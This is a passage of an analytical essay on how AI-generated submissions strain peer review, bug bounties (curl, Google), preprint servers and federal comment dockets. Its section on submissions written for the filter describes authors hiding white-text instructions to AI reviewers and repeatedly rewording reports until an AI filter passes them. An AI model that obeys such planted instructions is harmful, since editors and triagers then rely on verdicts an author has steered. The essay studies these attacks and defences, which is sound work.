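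In Nitu's own tests, Splunk's tool proposed verdicts up to 20 times faster than manual triage. The tests covered hundreds of runs over two months, but Nitu was correcting the tool throughout, so they are weak evidence of how often it makes new kinds of mistake. Nitu refuses to give an accuracy figure, arguing that "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of cases with known answers. Splunk tracks reopened cases and changed verdicts.

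### AI reviews at conferences

The largest trial of AI in peer review took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system made five passes over each paper, looking at its story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced every review within a day, for less than $1 per paper.

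Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. On a five-point scale, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary and people knew which reviews came from the AI, so these ratings may partly reflect what they already thought of it.

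Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 versions of published papers, each with one error that a model had planted. The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%). Survey respondents similarly complained that the AI was bad at judging how new or important a paper was. Editors need that judgment at triage, when they have to choose among many competent papers.

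The AAAI pilot gave human reviewers an AI review to read on top of their usual work, often one longer than they wanted. It wasn't designed to save time. If each AI review took two reviewers and one senior committee member ten minutes each to read, the total was about 11,500 hours.

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, in which the AI commented on reviews instead of papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) split the papers at random into three groups, where none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group.

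Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these 100 from reviews whose writers used most of the feedback, so the average improvement was surely smaller. Papers in the feedback groups were accepted 32.3% of the time, against 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies, so the feedback seems to have improved reviews without reducing anyone's work.

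Neither trial shows whether AI could take over some of the reviewers' work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it compares individual criticisms from AI and human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. An agent running GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combination of the three, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

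These models are already several versions old, and newer ones probably do better. But every paper in the sample was eventually published, so the study doesn't measure how well AI recognises papers that journals should reject. The scientists needed about nine and a half minutes to check each criticism in a review, so an editor checking five as carefully would need about 48 minutes.

Kim and colleagues object to scoring AI reviewers by whether they agree with human reviewers. When paired panels at NeurIPS reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI that disagrees with a panel may therefore be no worse than a second panel.

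Authors can also use AI feedback to check their papers before they submit. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) summarises pilots of a Google tool at ICML and at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. In the pilots, 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of theory authors found gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. Catching these gaps before submission saves referees from having to find them, but the feedback also shows authors what an AI reviewer will look for.

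### Submissions written for the filter

Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, for example in white text on a white page. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that an audit in July 2025 found such instructions in 18 preprints. That number is small, but the audit would have missed any instructions that were hidden well. AI triage of bug reports is at least as vulnerable, because anyone can put instructions in a report.

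Elastic's main defence is to limit what its agent can do. The agent can't write to the submitter or open a ticket, and it never holds the password for the HackerOne account. If a submitter tricks it into recommending a worthless claim, the only harm is probably some wasted time for an engineer. An attacker would have much more to gain from a system that could pay bounties or reject reports by itself.

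Gans argues in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (2025) that hidden instructions can sometimes help. Suppose AI reviews take little effort but are bad, and referees use them for every paper. The reviews then carry so little information that the review system can collapse. If journals catch hidden instructions some of the time, only people with weak papers risk using them, so catching one reveals that the paper is weak. This gives referees a reason to read some papers themselves. The benefit disappears once AI reviews are reasonably good, and strong detection is then best. Kim and colleagues' results suggest we are already closer to that case.

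Authors can also influence a filter without hiding anything. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 10% of invalid reports, and each rewording of a report has the same independent chance of passing. Someone with a copy of the filter can test 22 versions and have a 90% chance that at least one passes. They then send the company only that version, so a quota on submissions doesn't stop them. Real rewordings won't be fully independent, but each attempt costs very little.

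Fourie considers a journal that can't read every submission. Suppose 600 of 1,000 papers are good, and expert referees have time for a random 250. If the journal rejects the rest unread, it approves 150 papers, all good, and turns away 450 good ones. If it instead gives the rest to an AI screen that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, it approves about 548 papers, of which 89% are good.

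Fourie measures the value of approval by the gap between the shares of good papers among approved and unapproved papers. With the screen, 89% of approved papers and 25% of unapproved papers are good, a gap of 64 percentage points. Without it, every approved paper is good, but so are 53% of unapproved papers, so the gap is only 47 points. When fewer than about 41% of papers are good, rejecting unread papers gives the larger gap. But if authors can easily fix whatever the screen looks for without improving the research, all 750 screened papers pass, and the share of good papers among those approved falls from 89% to 67%. A screen that did well in a trial may therefore do much worse once authors can use it too.

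Lovén distinguishes factual checks, such as whether the code runs or a cited paper exists, from judgments of how convincing a paper sounds. Factual checks are harder to game because an author can pass one only by making the fact true or faking the evidence, and a journal can look for fakes. When the check is how convincing a paper sounds, AI helps writers as much as screeners, so neither gains a lasting advantage. Factual checks still have gaps. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that developers fix many flaws without announcing them. A model can describe one of those old fixes as a new discovery, and there may be no public record to contradict it.

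AI triage catches fewer bad reports when submitters have already checked their drafts with the same model. Suppose 100 draft reports are wrong, and a model can recognise the mistake in 80 of them. A submitter who checks with that model drops those 80 and sends the other 20, and a triager who uses the same model passes all 20. A different model with an independent 80% chance of spotting each mistake would stop 16 of them. The company still benefits from the 80 reports that never arrive, but its own filter adds nothing.

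Models may also favour their own output. If a filter does, it could rank a careful submission written without AI below a worse AI-written one. Combined with the penalty for disclosing AI use, this bias would give the advantage to people who use AI and don't admit it.

### When reviewers stop reading

Reviewers can use the same models. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted, and these often gave higher scores than reviews by people alone. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models what happens when reviewers can get an AI to write a plausible report on a paper they haven't read.

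Each potential reviewer in the model can decline, do the work, or submit an AI report. Declining gives a payoff of zero. Accepting brings a baseline payoff R, which is negative because of deadlines and administration. A real review also earns a reward ψ for looking diligent and costs effort c, which is lower for conscientious people. An AI report takes no effort and earns γψ, where γ measures how plausible it looks. Submitting one beats declining once

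γ ≥ −R/ψ.

Suppose R is −3, ψ is 5, and reviewers' effort, c, is spread evenly from 0 to 5. A real review is worth 2 − c to the reviewer, so 40% of people are willing to do one. As long as γ is below 0.6, everybody else declines, so if an editor gets three reports, all three are real. At 0.6, the other 60% start accepting and sending AI reports. Recruiting becomes much easier, but on average only 1.2 of the three reports are real. If γ rises to 0.8, some of the people who wrote real reviews also switch to AI reports, and the average falls to 0.6.

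Authors compete by polishing their papers, although the journal accepts the same number however much they polish. When reviewers don't read carefully, authors gain in one way, because polish makes less difference and they spend less time on it. Hakobyan concludes that an editor should tighten acceptance standards before AI reports take over, but loosen them and invest in detecting AI reports afterwards. Detection makes polishing worthwhile again, and a higher acceptance rate compensates authors for the extra work.

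The advice to loosen standards depends on the model's rule that reforms mustn't leave authors worse off. A journal that cares only about its readers has no such reason to compensate authors. The model also assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection. If they considered it, a 30% chance of losing the reward would make AI reports unprofitable in the example, even at γ = 0.8. The reviewers who had been sending them would decline again, and the editor would again receive fewer but real reviews.

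Hakobyan also treats an AI report as pure noise, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kim and colleagues. The better objection to a referee secretly submitting an AI report is that the editor could have generated the same report for a dollar. In *What to do about AI referee reports*, Gans proposes that editors generate an AI report themselves, so they can see what a referee adds to it.

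### Who should see the AI's assessment

Once the editor has an AI report, someone must decide whether to share it with the referees. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) shows that sharing it can make each referee more accurate but still leave the editor knowing less, because the referees then make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two referees has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, both miss it 9% of the time. Now suppose an AI report cuts a referee's chance of missing it to 20%. If both referees rely on the report so much that they miss the same flaws, both miss it 20% of the time. If only one referee gets the report and they still work independently, both miss it 6% of the time. Real referees wouldn't miss exactly the same flaws, but the danger is plausible. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made overlapping criticisms 21% of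 the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

If both referees already secretly consult similar AI tools, the 9% figure is wrong and the true one may be closer to 20%. An official AI report can then help if it replaces some of that private use, although giving it to one referee may still be better than giving it to both or to neither. Editors can also control an official tool more easily. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which gives the same warning about shared judgments, notes that editors can tune such a tool to their journal and log how referees use it.

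A journal could instead show referees the AI's report only after they submit their own reviews, which keeps it from influencing their first impressions. Gans points out that this isn't a complete solution, because referees who know that the AI will check the statistics may not bother to check them.

### Checking what the filter rejects

In the base-rate example, the filter rejected 860 reports, of which 5 were valid. The simplest way to look for such mistakes is to give triagers a random sample of the rejects, mixed in with ordinary work so that they don't know the model's verdict. If they review 100 of the 860, they have a 54% chance of finding none of the valid ones, so one clean audit is weak evidence that the filter makes no mistakes. After ten months like this, they would have checked 1,000 rejects and found about six mistakes, enough to show that the filter is rejecting valid reports.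 At an hour per report, the audit raises the triagers' monthly work from 140 hours to 240, still far below the 1,000 they would need without a filter.

Audits get harder as submissions increase. In the larger example, a sample of 100 from the 8,960 rejected reports would miss all 5 valid ones 95% of the time. A company could save effort by sampling more heavily from reports that the filter narrowly rejected. It could also send old, confirmed reports through the filter to see whether they pass, although the model may recognise flaws that have become public.

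Appeals let submitters contribute what they know. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) argues that authors should be able to see and challenge an AI assessment of their work, and that the AI should only show referees where to look. But appeals also take triagers' time. If half of the people whose valid reports were rejected appeal, along with a tenth of the rest, the triagers get about 88 appeals and recover two or three valid reports. If agents appeal every rejection automatically, the triagers get 860 appeals. A small deposit on appeals, refunded when the appeal succeeds, would discourage this without charging people for the first submission.

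Splunk reduces the need for appeals by letting its tool label a report a duplicate or a false alarm only when it has positive evidence. If the evidence is missing or two AI reviews conflict, the case stays open for a person. This leaves more work for people than a filter that rejects whatever it can't confirm, but it protects valid but badly written reports.

The last safeguard is to keep some submissions away from the AI. A journal could send a random 5% of papers to referees who receive no AI report, and compare their reviews with the rest. Gans suggests a broader version, in which the journal randomly varies who sees the assessment and compares how often referees disagree, without needing to know which papers were good. Withholding the AI report would also keep some referees in practice at reviewing without AI, although nobody can be sure that they aren't using it on their own.

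## Ending rewards and closing the channel

Quotas, deposits and AI triage all leave the channel open and the reward in place. An organisation can also *end the reward*, so that a valid submission no longer earns money, or *close the channel* by refusing a whole class of submissions unread, such as everything from outsiders, everything on one topic, or everything that arrives in July.

Ending the reward removes only one of the reasons to submit. If a valid submission earns money M and brings other benefits worth B, such as public credit, the break-even chance for one that costs c to produce is

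c / (M + B).

Suppose a bounty pays $1,200 and the credit for a successful report is worth $50. To break even, an agent's report that costs $1 needs a 0.08% chance of success, and a report that takes a person 20 hours at $30 an hour needs a 48% chance. Without the bounty, the agent needs a 2% chance, and the person loses money even if the report is certain to succeed. Ending the bounty discourages agents from sending reports that will almost certainly fail, but it also discourages slow, careful work, while an agent that is right one time in ten still has reason to submit.

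### curl's bounty

curl started its first proper bounty in April 2019. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, later took over paying the rewards, which were roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. In the first five and a half years, Stenberg counted 477 reports. Of these, 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. The money went to only 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of the 69 rewards. Stenberg called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success".

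By January 2026, curl's reward program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, but fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the seven security team members worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. If a typical report took three people an hour each, the team spent about 20 hours per confirmed vulnerability at the earlier confirmation rate and at least 60 at the 2025 rate.

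Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, a weekly newsletter, counted twelve HackerOne reports in one week, none of them confirmed. Good reports arrived by email that same week. AI tools could already find real bugs in curl. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* reports that two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, used theirs to produce a list of 809 possible issues, about 15% of which led to fixes. The models of 2025 were useful to skilled users, but most bounty hunters apparently lacked that skill.

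Stenberg tried milder measures first. The Linux news site LWN describes a form that made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging for reports, but decided that refunds and international payments would create more work and keep out some people with real findings.

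The curl project ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026. It also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting feature, and Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, promised to keep banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent slop.

### Before and after

| Period | Bounty | Platform | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | 477 in total | 15% |
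| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About two a week in the first half, more later | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer | At least one |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day | Twelve awaiting release |

Reports fell at first after curl ended the bounty, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions, partly because curl had changed platforms on the same day. Some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub's system also lacked features the team needed, such as private comments among team members and a way to publish invalid reports. On March 1, curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the volume of reports soon passed its old level.

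The reward, the platform and the models all changed within about two months. Many people had also learned from news coverage that curl no longer paid for reports and that it mocked bad ones. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty has since paused submissions, so the money might have stopped anyway.

When somebody asked on social media what curl had done to improve its reports in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In support of this, maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend in his informal poll, and not all of them had recently dropped a bounty. HackerOne's figures also suggest that the bounty wasn't the only cause of curl's problems. Ruby, Node and Rails paid for reports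 too, but their volumes stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply.

The best evidence that money attracts bad reports comes from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open source projects. It received reports directly and through Huntr, a platform that offered bounties for flaws in some of the foundation's projects. According to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, most reports from both sources involved language models, but those from Huntr seemed especially sloppy. The models were the same and the software was roughly the same, but only Huntr advertised a reward. The foundation gives no figures, and the two channels may attract different people for other reasons. Still, I would guess that curl now gets so many good reports because models have improved, and so few bad ones partly because it offers no reward.

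Ending the bounty doesn't seem to have greatly reduced the number of vulnerabilities people find in curl. In May, Stenberg expected the year's published vulnerabilities to reach thirty before the end of June, and the September and October releases added 32 more. The bounty produced 87 in almost seven years. The comparison is loose, because the later finders had much better tools, but it suggests that credit is now enough to keep people looking. Aisle, for example, advertises the flaws it finds in curl.

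### A month without reports

The good reports tired the curl team more than the junk had. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on reports and worried about the rest of the team.

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until the morning of August 3, and that reports sent by email would go unread. Paying customers kept their support. The rules for organisations that assign their own entries (CVEs) in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities normally require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg went ahead anyway, reasoning that a higher body could step in if necessary. It never had to step in.

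Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt better within days. They took holidays, reviewed waiting pull requests, and worked on neglected parts of curl. Only one person tried to get round the closure by writing to Stenberg's private address. No company bought a support contract out of concern, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though they may not have noticed the closure.

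The team expected a flood of reports in August. At May's rate, more than 30 should have been waiting, but only seven arrived in the first week, including one that described a real, low-severity vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, in that week's newsletter). The closure therefore seems to have prevented some reports instead of just delaying them. This helps the team's workload, but the benefit to users is less clear because nobody knows whether the missing reports were worthless, went to other projects, or described flaws that somebody is now keeping quiet about. By September 5, curl had a long queue again, mostly from Aisle.

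curl was probably lucky with the timing. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl had published only two other flaws of high severity since 2021. The team confirmed it within hours, cut two weeks from the release cycle, and shipped a fix on October 14, 29 days after the report. If Tong had found it on July 1, the closure would have added 33 days to that.

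Three such flaws in under six years means about a 4% chance of one turning up in a given month. The chance is presumably higher now that the tools are better, but a month's rest still looks like a reasonable risk for a team close to burning out.

### Refusing to keep minor flaws private

A month off didn't reduce the work for long, so curl permanently closed part of the channel. Since October 26, researchers have had to post flaws of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues and use HackerOne only for serious ones. Stenberg estimates that over 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly less than serious.

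Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now help assess it, write the fix and look for related mistakes. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before most users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws. A researcher could also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but this risk seems small because reporters hardly ever understate what they have found.

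curl considered ignoring low-severity flaws completely, but a researcher can appeal, and somebody else would then assign the CVE. Instead, the team has raised the bar for calling something a vulnerability. It applied the new standard in November to 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that curl had signed up for. The team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. Most of the bugs were ones that no user had ever run into, and Stenberg may leave the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

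Curl received hundreds of reports in recent months, and all of them involved AI. If Stenberg ignored every AI-assisted report, as people who dislike AI often tell him to, he would be closing the channel to everybody.

### Google's freeze

Google's open source bounty covers software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026, its team began demanding stronger proof because many AI-generated reports made up how to trigger a flaw or described bugs that hardly mattered, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, according to the rules page quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

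Despite the freeze, Google still handles reports that arrived before October, and its cloud bounty may accept flaws in some of the same code if they affect cloud products. Researchers can also submit to its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open source projects. Paying for a patch instead of a report makes the submitter do more of the work, although somebody at Google still has to review the patch.

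Google isn't doing this to save money. ThaiCERT reports that it paid researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. Google has far more staff than curl, but the vast majority of the automated submissions it received were still invalid in October, months after curl's had become mostly accurate. Google was paying for reports and curl wasn't, which fits the Apache comparison, though Google is also a much more famous target.

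Google could have stopped paying for reports but kept accepting them, as curl did. That would have kept a route open for somebody who finds a dangerous flaw in Go and doesn't care about the money. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to accept reports again.

### Queues that must never miss anything

Casey Ellis thinks triage is breaking because platforms such as Bugcrowd promised never to dismiss a real flaw. To keep that promise, triagers have to work on every plausible report until they can rule it out. With so many reports, the promise fails anyway, because a real flaw at the back of a long queue is effectively missed. A valuable macOS flaw was reportedly lost this way among the reports sent to Apple.

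A team with 100 hours a month can handle 50 reports if proving one wrong takes two hours. If 200 arrive and 20 describe real flaws, the team will find about five of those flaws by taking reports in random order. Suppose it instead spends half its time looking at every report for 15 minutes, then gives the 25 most promising two hours each. If those 25 include 12 of the real flaws, the team finds 12 and misses eight because it chose to drop the other reports. Under the strict rule, the team would have missed 15 because it ran out of time, without anyone deciding to drop them.

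Closing the channel abandons the promise much more drastically, since the team misses everything while it is closed. Ellis' own objection to restricting reports applies fully here, because the flaws stay in the software. curl's split by severity fits the argument better, because it accepts more risk on the least important flaws and reserves the team's private attention for the few that could do real damage.

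### Closing the door to code

tldraw, a company that makes a drawing library with publicly available code, began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders in January 2026. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, complained that many AI-written contributions showed little understanding of the code and that their authors disappeared when somebody asked a question. Ruiz called the policy temporary, until GitHub offered better controls, which it has since begun to do.

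Some of the trouble had started inside tldraw. Ruiz had been using an AI tool to turn quick notes into full descriptions of problems, some of which were wrong, and outsiders' agents then wrote code to solve them. Ruiz also asked why a project should want code from strangers now that writing it is easy. If a maintainer can get an agent to make a change in ten minutes and check it in 20, a stranger's version that takes 40 minutes to review takes ten minutes longer, even if it is good. Clear descriptions of problems would be more useful, and outsiders can still send those.

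This reasoning works better for tldraw than for most projects. tldraw pays its developers, so it can hire new ones, while a volunteer project that stops accepting contributions from strangers also turns away its future maintainers. Other projects may not need to go so far. curl runs about 200 automated checks on each pull request, and its maintainers don't look at a pull request until it passes them. So in January, Stenberg still considered pull requests much less of a problem than security reports.

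### Closing the door to kinds of paper

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. A review article summarises other people's research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Neither needs new results, so a language model can write a passable one very quickly. arXiv had been getting hundreds of review articles a month and considered most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. It had never officially promised to take either kind, and its moderators had accepted them only at their discretion.

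The rule is easy to apply, because a moderator only has to look at proof of acceptance. But the work of judging the paper falls on referees, who are also in short supply. If a moderator saves half an hour on each paper and three referees would each spend four hours on it, the rule saves time overall only if fewer than one in 24 of these papers go to referees who wouldn't have seen them otherwise. Authors with something urgent to say about a new technology also have to wait months or post it somewhere with fewer readers.

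SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting papers about AI for three months. A paper's topic is even easier to recognise than its type, but it has less to do with quality. Under this rule, a sociologist who had spent two years interviewing warehouse workers about AI would have to wait just like someone who had generated an essay on the future of intelligence that morning. Three months is a tolerable delay for most research of that kind, but a permanent ban would exclude one of the main subjects that social scientists now study.

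### How long to stay closed

Closing a channel saves reviewers' time but loses valid reports. As a simple estimate, if a report takes h hours to review and has a chance p of being valid, the team spends an average of h/p hours for each valid report, so closing makes sense when a valid report is worth less than that. At three hours per report, the threshold for curl was about 60 hours in 2025, when about 5% of reports were valid, and 20 hours in 2026, when about 15% were. By this measure, curl had a stronger case for closing in 2025 than in 2026, when it did close. The formula leaves out exhaustion, though. If two of a team's seven members burn out and leave, the team permanently loses their hours, which is a much greater loss than a month of missed reports.

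A pause makes most sense when something will have changed by the time it ends. curl's maintainers came back rested, but they had the same rules and soon faced the same queue. The lasting change came only in October. A published end date also helps, because a researcher who knows that reports resume on August 3 has a reason to keep a flaw private until then. If reporting is closed indefinitely, the researcher may publish the flaw, sell it or forget about it.

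If a project added an emergency route for critical flaws, most reporters would probably try to use it, because reporters routinely exaggerate severity. The project could open the route only to people who had already reported a real flaw, or ask strangers for a deposit. At curl, the first option would have covered Aisle and the 27 people who had earned rewards by late 2024, but not necessarily a first-time reporter with the worst flaw of the year.

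## Public comment dockets, where submitters have a right to be heard

curl could stop taking reports for a month because it had never owed anybody a review. A US federal agency that proposes a regulation does owe the public one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), it must publish most proposed rules and let "interested persons" send written data, views or arguments. It can close the docket on a published date, usually after 30 to 60 days, and ignore whatever arrives later. Until then, it has to take comments from everybody.

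### What an agency has to answer

The agency must consider the relevant comments and explain its final decision, but it doesn't have to do what commenters ask or reply to each person. Courts expect it to respond to *significant* comments, roughly those making a point that, if true, would be a reason to change the rule. One answer can cover everyone who made the same point, so a single letter that makes five points can require more answers than 100,000 letters that all make the same one.

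Marcum and Paine (2026), former officials who had to read and answer comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the APA doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. So an agency can adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposes, provided it has good reasons and has dealt with the objections.

An agency that overlooks a significant point risks losing in court. Judges can find the rule "arbitrary" or "capricious" and strike it down, send it back for a better explanation, or pause it while a lawsuit continues. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one objection, about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. Missing one comment can do more damage than wrongly rejecting one journal paper, because the agency can lose a rule that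 took years to write.

The duty to consider comments comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, not the constitutional right to petition the government. That right protects people who send complaints, but the Supreme Court held in 1984 that it doesn't require officials to listen or reply. Congress could therefore narrow the duty, but an agency can't do so on its own.

### Which gates the law leaves open

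An agency can't cap the total number of comments, as a project might cap open pull requests, because that would exclude interested people who happened to write late. A quota of one comment per person is more defensible, since the APA doesn't specify how often someone may comment. But a person who found an error in the agency's data after commenting would have no way to report it. Many agencies also accept anonymous comments, so anyone could avoid the quota by leaving out their name. If someone had already commented under a stolen name, the quota would block the name's real owner.

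Federal courts charge filing fees, with waivers for the poor, so the right to petition doesn't seem to rule out every fee. The APA is the bigger obstacle, because it gives interested persons the opportunity to comment without making it depend on payment. A fee would also screen out the wrong people, because it deters those with less money at stake. Suppose a comment raises the chance of a change in the rule by 0.1%. The comment is worth $2 to a farmer who would gain $2,000 from the change and $50,000 to a company that would gain $50 million. A $5 fee would deter the farmer but not the company.

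Deposits also invite lawsuits over free speech, because the agency would be holding its critics' money and deciding which of them had been abusive. Penalties for fraud provide some of the same deterrence without charging anyone in advance, and New York State has used them against companies that faked comments.

A reputation gate that refuses comments from strangers conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act. It would also lose information, since the person who knows that a drain floods every spring may never have written to a federal agency before. An agency can still use reputation to decide what to read first, as long as it reads the rest later. It could also send a confirmation link to the email address on every named comment and continue to accept anonymous ones. The link would make it harder to impersonate people, and the anonymous option would still protect someone like a factory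 worker who knows that their employer's emissions figures are wrong.

### Three kinds of comment

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed this subject in Recommendation 2021-1. Balla's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report for ACUS, distinguishes the three kinds of comments named in its title, which people tend to lump together as "fake comments".

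*Mass comments* are large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments that an organisation has arranged. The signers are real people who usually mean what they sign. Staff who recognise the text need to read it only once, so the harm is small unless somebody treats the number of comments as a vote. ACUS encourages agencies to welcome one comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*.

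Computer-generated comments can take up a lot of reading time, especially if each is worded differently, and they can put invented experiences into the record. But people with poor English can also use a model to explain a real problem, and an argument about a rule has the same merit whether a person or a model wrote it.

*Malattributed comments* carry the name of somebody who didn't submit them. They wrong that person by publicly attributing to them an opinion they may not hold, and they mislead the agency about who is affected. An argument, such as a demonstration that the agency added up a column wrongly, holds no matter who signed it, but the value of testimony such as "I lost my health coverage under a rule like this" depends on whether such a person exists.

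One comment can belong to all three kinds, and one docket certainly can.

### The net neutrality docket

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). By comparison, Marcum and Paine count 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, the website that most agencies share. Their count excludes the net neutrality comments because the FCC runs its own system.

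The broadband industry paid for a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes. According to the Attorney General's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the industry hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of these firms made up the responses. The comments carried the names and personal details of real people who hadn't consented (Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*). Most of the remaining fakes opposed repeal, and a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

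The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. Even if all of that related to this docket, it would come to about 52 cents per comment, paid four years later. That might deter a marketing firm, but it is less of a threat to someone who can generate comments for almost nothing and is hard to trace.

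The bulk comments sent to the FCC about its net neutrality rules did not require a language model. Much of their text came from swapping synonyms in a template. If a sentence has eight parts and each part has three interchangeable phrasings, the template yields 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Analysts could find the template afterwards because the parts always came in the same order. By one such analysis, only about 800,000 comments were likely to be unique and authentic, and over 99% of those wanted to keep the rules, which the FCC repealed by three votes to two.

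A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but sent part of it back because the FCC had neglected the effects on public safety. Santa Clara County, whose firefighters rely on internet connections, and a few other commenters had raised this point, and their comments had more legal effect than the 18 million fake ones.

### A bot in an Idaho docket

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss tested generated comments that didn't follow a template. In October 2019, the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. This wasn't a rulemaking, but the comment process is similar. Weiss took 18,896 comments on comparable requests from 17 states, changed the place names to Idaho ones, and trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on them. The model produced 179,034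 different comments. Weiss reviewed 2,082, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days.

The form had no test for human users, and nothing blocked the program even though about 90% of its comments came from one university internet address. Its comments made up 1,001 of the 1,810 in the docket, or 55%. Weiss then identified them to the agency and withdrew them.

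In a survey, 108 people who had passed a test on easier examples each looked at 20 short comments, some of them written by the bot. Weiss offered a bonus for accuracy, but participants classified the bot's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

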